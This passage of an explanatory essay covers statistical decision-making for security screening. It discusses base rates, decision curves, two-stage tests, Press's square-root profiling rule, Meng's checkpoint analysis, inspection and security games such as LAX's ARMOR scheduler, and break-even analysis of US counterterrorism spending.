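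The agency therefore still needs the base rate to choose among the surviving tests. In Provost and Fawcett's example, innocent cases outnumber malicious ones by five to one. If both errors are equally harmful, the slope used to choose a test is 5. If a miss is 25 times as harmful as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, and a different test may be best. They recommend keeping every test on the hull and switching between them as conditions change. A bank that tracks its fraud can do this. An agency looking for spies lacks such data, but it can still stop paying for any test that falls below the hull.

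Medical researchers often compare tests with decision curves, which vary the action threshold p* instead of π. The curve shows a test's net benefit, for which *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives the formula

net benefit = π × s − (1 − π) × f × p*/(1 − p*)

where s is the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Doctors with different thresholds can then read the same graph. In the worked example, net benefit is the gain per applicant divided by B, so the $890 that the yes/no test gains at a π of 10⁻⁵ becomes 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. A perfect test would have a net benefit of π.

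*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains that using a test is better than treating nobody if the positive predictive value is above the threshold, and better than treating everybody if the share of sick people among those who test negative is below it. When the base rate π is 10⁻⁵, the yes/no test is worth using at any threshold between about one in 990,000 and one in 1,112. When π is 10⁻⁹, the limits are about one in 10 billion and one in 11 million.

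The two ranges do not overlap, and the agency's threshold of one in 100,000 lies only in the first. Medical researchers can usually estimate π from the patients in their study, but the agency would have to draw a separate curve for every base rate it considered possible. Decision curves are useful when people disagree about the costs of errors but agree about π, whereas the agency has settled on the costs and is uncertain about π.

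### Two tests in a row

Stronger evidence also makes π matter less. Failing two independent tests gives a combined Λ of 8,100, close to the 10,000 that would justify an investigation at every π in the agency's range. Of a million innocent applicants, 10,000 fail the first test and only 100 of those fail the second. Investigating people who fail both is worthwhile if π is above 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, so officials can agree to it even if their estimates of π differ by a factor of several thousand.

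The combined Λ falls if the tests' errors are correlated. The table assumes that malicious applicants who fail the first test still fail the second 90% of the time.

| Innocent people who fail the second test after failing the first | Innocent people who fail both, per million | Combined Λ | Break-even π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 8,100 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10% | 1,000 | 810 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
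| 50% | 5,000 | 162 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 90% | 9,000 | 90 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

In the last row, innocent people who have failed once are as likely to fail again as malicious ones, so the second test adds no evidence. Two polygraph examinations of the same anxious person might come close to this, but a polygraph followed by a check of bank records probably would not.

The agency can measure the share in the first column without finding any spies, by giving the second test to 300 people who failed the first and whom investigators then cleared. About three will fail again if the errors are independent, and about 30 will if the true share is 10%.

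Requiring two flags also lets more malicious people through, because anyone who passes the first test never takes the second. The two tests together catch 81% of malicious applicants instead of 90%, and a test that a trained attacker can beat makes a poor first stage. If each second test costs $50, testing 10,000 people and investigating 100 costs about 60 cents per applicant, and the programme breaks even at a π of about 7 × 10⁻⁹. A little less than a quarter of the agency's range, counted in powers of ten, falls below that break-even point.

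Rava and Gang suggest another way to use a second stage. Their method has two cutoffs and makes no decision about people who score between them. In the worked example, the agency could flag everyone above 2.33, clear everyone below 0.67 and refer the rest for further assessment. It would then wrongly flag 1% of innocent applicants and wrongly clear 1% of malicious ones. But it would also refer 24% of all applicants, which is practical only if the further assessment costs little.

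### The square-root rule

If the agency knows or assumes that a population contains exactly one culprit, it no longer needs π. It needs only each person's probability p of being the culprit, and these probabilities add up to 1. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), Press asked how often a checkpoint should pick each person for a closer look if it keeps no record of whom it has already checked.

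Let p be the chance that a given person is the culprit, and q the chance that any one check falls on that person. If that person is the culprit, finding them takes 1/q checks on average, so the expected number of checks is the sum of p/q over all N people.

Choosing people uniformly sets every q to 1/N, which makes the sum N. Choosing them in proportion to risk sets q = p, which makes every term 1 and the sum again N, so this kind of profiling is no faster than picking people at random.

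Moving a tiny share of the checks from one person to another raises the sum of p/q by the first person's p/q² per unit moved and lowers it by the second person's p/q². At the best allocation no such move lowers the sum, so p/q² must be the same for everyone, which makes q proportional to the square root of p.

For example, if 100 people out of 1,000 are each nine times as likely to be the culprit as each of the other 900, there is an even chance that the culprit is one of the 100.

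| Rule | Checks spent on the 100 | Checks needed if the culprit is one of them | Checks needed otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 200 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Square root of risk | 25% | 400 | 1,200 | 800 |

Checking people in proportion to risk finds the culprit quickly when the culprit is in the high-risk group, but it loses as much time when the culprit is not, because it keeps rechecking the same 100 people. The average number of checks equals N because of these repeats, not because innocent people vastly outnumber terrorists, as Scientific American's *Math against Profiling* argued. The repeats matter only because the checkpoint keeps no record of whom it has checked. If the agency could list all 1,000 people and check each one once, starting with the riskiest, it would need about 300 checks on average.

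The square-root rule also reduces the effect of errors in the estimated risks. If an official wrongly thinks a group is nine times as risky as everyone else, its members are checked three times as often under the square-root rule and nine times as often under the proportional rule. If the 100 people in the example were really no riskier than the rest, the square-root rule would take 1,120 checks on average and the proportional rule 1,640, compared with 1,000 if everyone were checked equally often.

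Even so, the derivation assumes that the probabilities are right. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations*, state this assumption, along with the assumptions that there is exactly one culprit and that no innocent person ever looks guilty under inspection. These assumptions suit a customs office that has a credible tip about one container on a ship carrying 5,000. On an ordinary day there is probably no culprit, and the rule does not show whether to search or when to stop. Hoogstrate and Klaassen suggest further research on cases where the number of culprits, and therefore the base rate, is unknown, and call this highly relevant to security screening.

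They also show that people who pass a checkpoint more often should face a lower chance of inspection each time. If two travellers are equally suspicious and one flies ten times as often, the frequent flyer should be a tenth as likely as the other to be inspected on each flight.

### When the attacker needs only one chance

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, argued that Press had solved the wrong problem for airports. A bomber who boards the aircraft will not return for a second check, so Meng wanted to minimise the chance that the attacker gets through the first. The best rule is then to check as many of the riskiest people as staff can handle. Meng also found that the formula in a later article by Press could give a person a chance of selection above 100%.

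Meng's example has 880 passengers, exactly one of them a terrorist, and enough staff to check 220 of them. Forty passengers each have a 1% chance of being the terrorist, 200 each have a 0.25% chance, and the other 640 each have one chance in 6,400. The last column of the table, which is an addition to Meng's example, covers the case where the terrorists know the rule and send somebody from the lowest-risk group.

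| Rule | Chance of escape if the risks are right | Chance of escape if terrorists choose whom to send |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 75% | 75% |
| Square root of risk | 34% | 87.5% |
| Riskiest first | 15% | 100% |

Meng noted that terrorists might exploit any rule that checks some people more than others, but did not model this. Checking the riskiest people first is by far the best policy if the estimated risks are right, but it is useless if terrorists can find a recruit whom the agency considers safe. Checking everyone equally gives up most of the benefit of information about passengers, but terrorists cannot make it less effective by changing whom they send.

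The best rule also depends on how many chances there are to check a culprit. In Meng's example, a culprit who faced 15 or more independent chances of being checked would be more likely to escape under the square-root rule than if everyone were checked equally often, because the square-root rule checks each low-risk person only an eighth of the time. Meng proves that as the number of chances grows, the rule that minimises the probability of escape approaches checking everyone equally often.

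### Random inspections

Inspections may also deter attackers. Under the earlier condition, an attacker gives up when the chance of capture exceeds G/(G + F), which depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose and not on π. Suppose a spy could sell the site's plans for $50,000 and would pay $150,000 to stay out of prison. The chance of capture then has to exceed 25%. If an inspection catches a spy 90% of the time, the agency has to inspect a random 28% of applicants, and the spy has to believe that it does.

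The agency still needs a base rate to decide whether the inspections are worth the money. Inspecting 28% of applicants at $1,000 each costs about $280 per applicant overall. With $100 million at stake, deterrence is worth that cost only if more than about 2.8 in a million applicants would be malicious without the inspections. That rate includes people whom inspections keep away, so it differs from the π that screening records reflect.

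Once inspections have deterred everybody, the agency is tempted to stop them, and if it does, the spies return. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Suppose for simplicity that every inspected spy is caught. If neither side can commit in advance, then at equilibrium neither gains by changing its behaviour. Spies are indifferent between applying and staying away when the chance of inspection is G/(G + F). The agency is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the share of spies among applicants is C/(C + B).

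That share is the action threshold p*, or one in 100,000. In this model the base rate depends on the agency's costs and not on how many people would like to attack it, as long as there are enough of them to reach that share. A longer prison sentence reduces the number of inspections needed but doesn't change the share of spies.

The same happens when the attacker chooses a place. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) describes an earlier result about someone who hides in one of several boxes and can move after each failed search. The hider's best plan is to make every box equally attractive to the searcher, which means hiding more often where a search takes longer or is more likely to miss. If an analyst estimated each box's base rate from past cases, the estimates would reflect how slow or unreliable the search of each box was.

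An agency does better if it can commit to a schedule first. In a security game, the defender chooses a random schedule, and the attacker learns how often each target is guarded and then picks the best one. Suppose an airport has one patrol for two terminals. An attack is worth 3 to the attacker at the first terminal and 1 at the second if the terminal is unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded. If the patrol always stays at the first terminal, the attacker goes to the second and gains 1. If it splits its time equally, the attacker goes to the first and gains 1.5 on average. If it spends three quarters of its time at the first terminal, the attacker gains 0.75 on average at either, and no other schedule keeps the attacker's gain lower.

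In 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a scheduling program designed by computer scientists at the University of Southern California, led by Milind Tambe. It chooses when to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals to send dog teams to. People who draw up schedules by hand tend to fall into patterns, even when they try not to. ARMOR chooses at random, giving more important targets a higher chance of coverage.

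The airport did not need to estimate how often terrorists would attack, because that number affects how many patrols to pay for, not where to send them. But it did have to estimate how much each target was worth to both sides and how likely each type of attacker was. Officials who disagree about whether a car bomber or a gunman is more likely may therefore get different schedules from the same program. The method also does little against attackers who do not fear capture. In November 2013 a gunman attacked a security checkpoint at the airport, where officers were certain to be present, and killed one of them. Inspections can catch such people but not deter them, and whether that is worth the cost depends on how many there are.

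### How many attacks a measure has to prevent

Spending decisions can start from the same question. John Mueller, whose estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism were the lowest in the comparison of experts, has worked with the engineer Mark Stewart on the cost of American counterterrorism. Instead of estimating how often terrorists attack, they calculate how often terrorists would have to attack for a measure to pay for itself:

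attacks per year = annual cost/(loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

In 2011 they applied this to the rise in US spending on homeland security since 2001, about $75 billion a year. They assumed that the extra spending removed 45% of the risk, and considered an attack that would do $100 million of damage, like the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010. The spending would be worthwhile only if, without it, 1,667 such attacks would succeed every year, or more than four a day. Even allowing for the uncertainty in π, that rate is not believable.

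The obvious criticism is that small attacks account for little of the harm the spending is meant to prevent, since most of the deaths came on a single day in 2001. The same formula gives very different answers for larger attacks.

| Loss per attack | Rate at which $75 billion a year breaks even |
|---|---|
| $100 million (car bomb) | 1,667 a year |
| $200 billion (roughly the scale of 11 September 2001) | one every 14 months |
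| $4 trillion (Bunn's figure for a nuclear attack) | one every 24 years |

For attacks on the scale of 11 September, the conclusion still holds. Clauset and Woodard's highest main estimate, a 35% chance of at least one in 40 years, implies a rate of about 1% a year for the whole world. For the spending to break even, the rate in the United States alone would have to be about 80 times that. For nuclear attacks, the break-even rate is about 4.2% a year. Allison's forecast implies 6.9%, Bunn's main example 3.4% and Mueller's own figures practically zero, so the answer depends on whose estimate is used.

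The 45% risk reduction is as much a guess as any base rate, and the result depends on it just as much. If the spending removed only 10% of the risk, the break-even number of car bombs would be 7,500 a year. The reduction is also unlikely to be the same for every kind of attack, since most of the money has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. A government that applied the formula to each measure separately could not use the risk of a nuclear bomb to justify airport body scanners. It would have to estimate how much each measure reduces each risk, and for the rarest attacks there are no results to base that estimate on.
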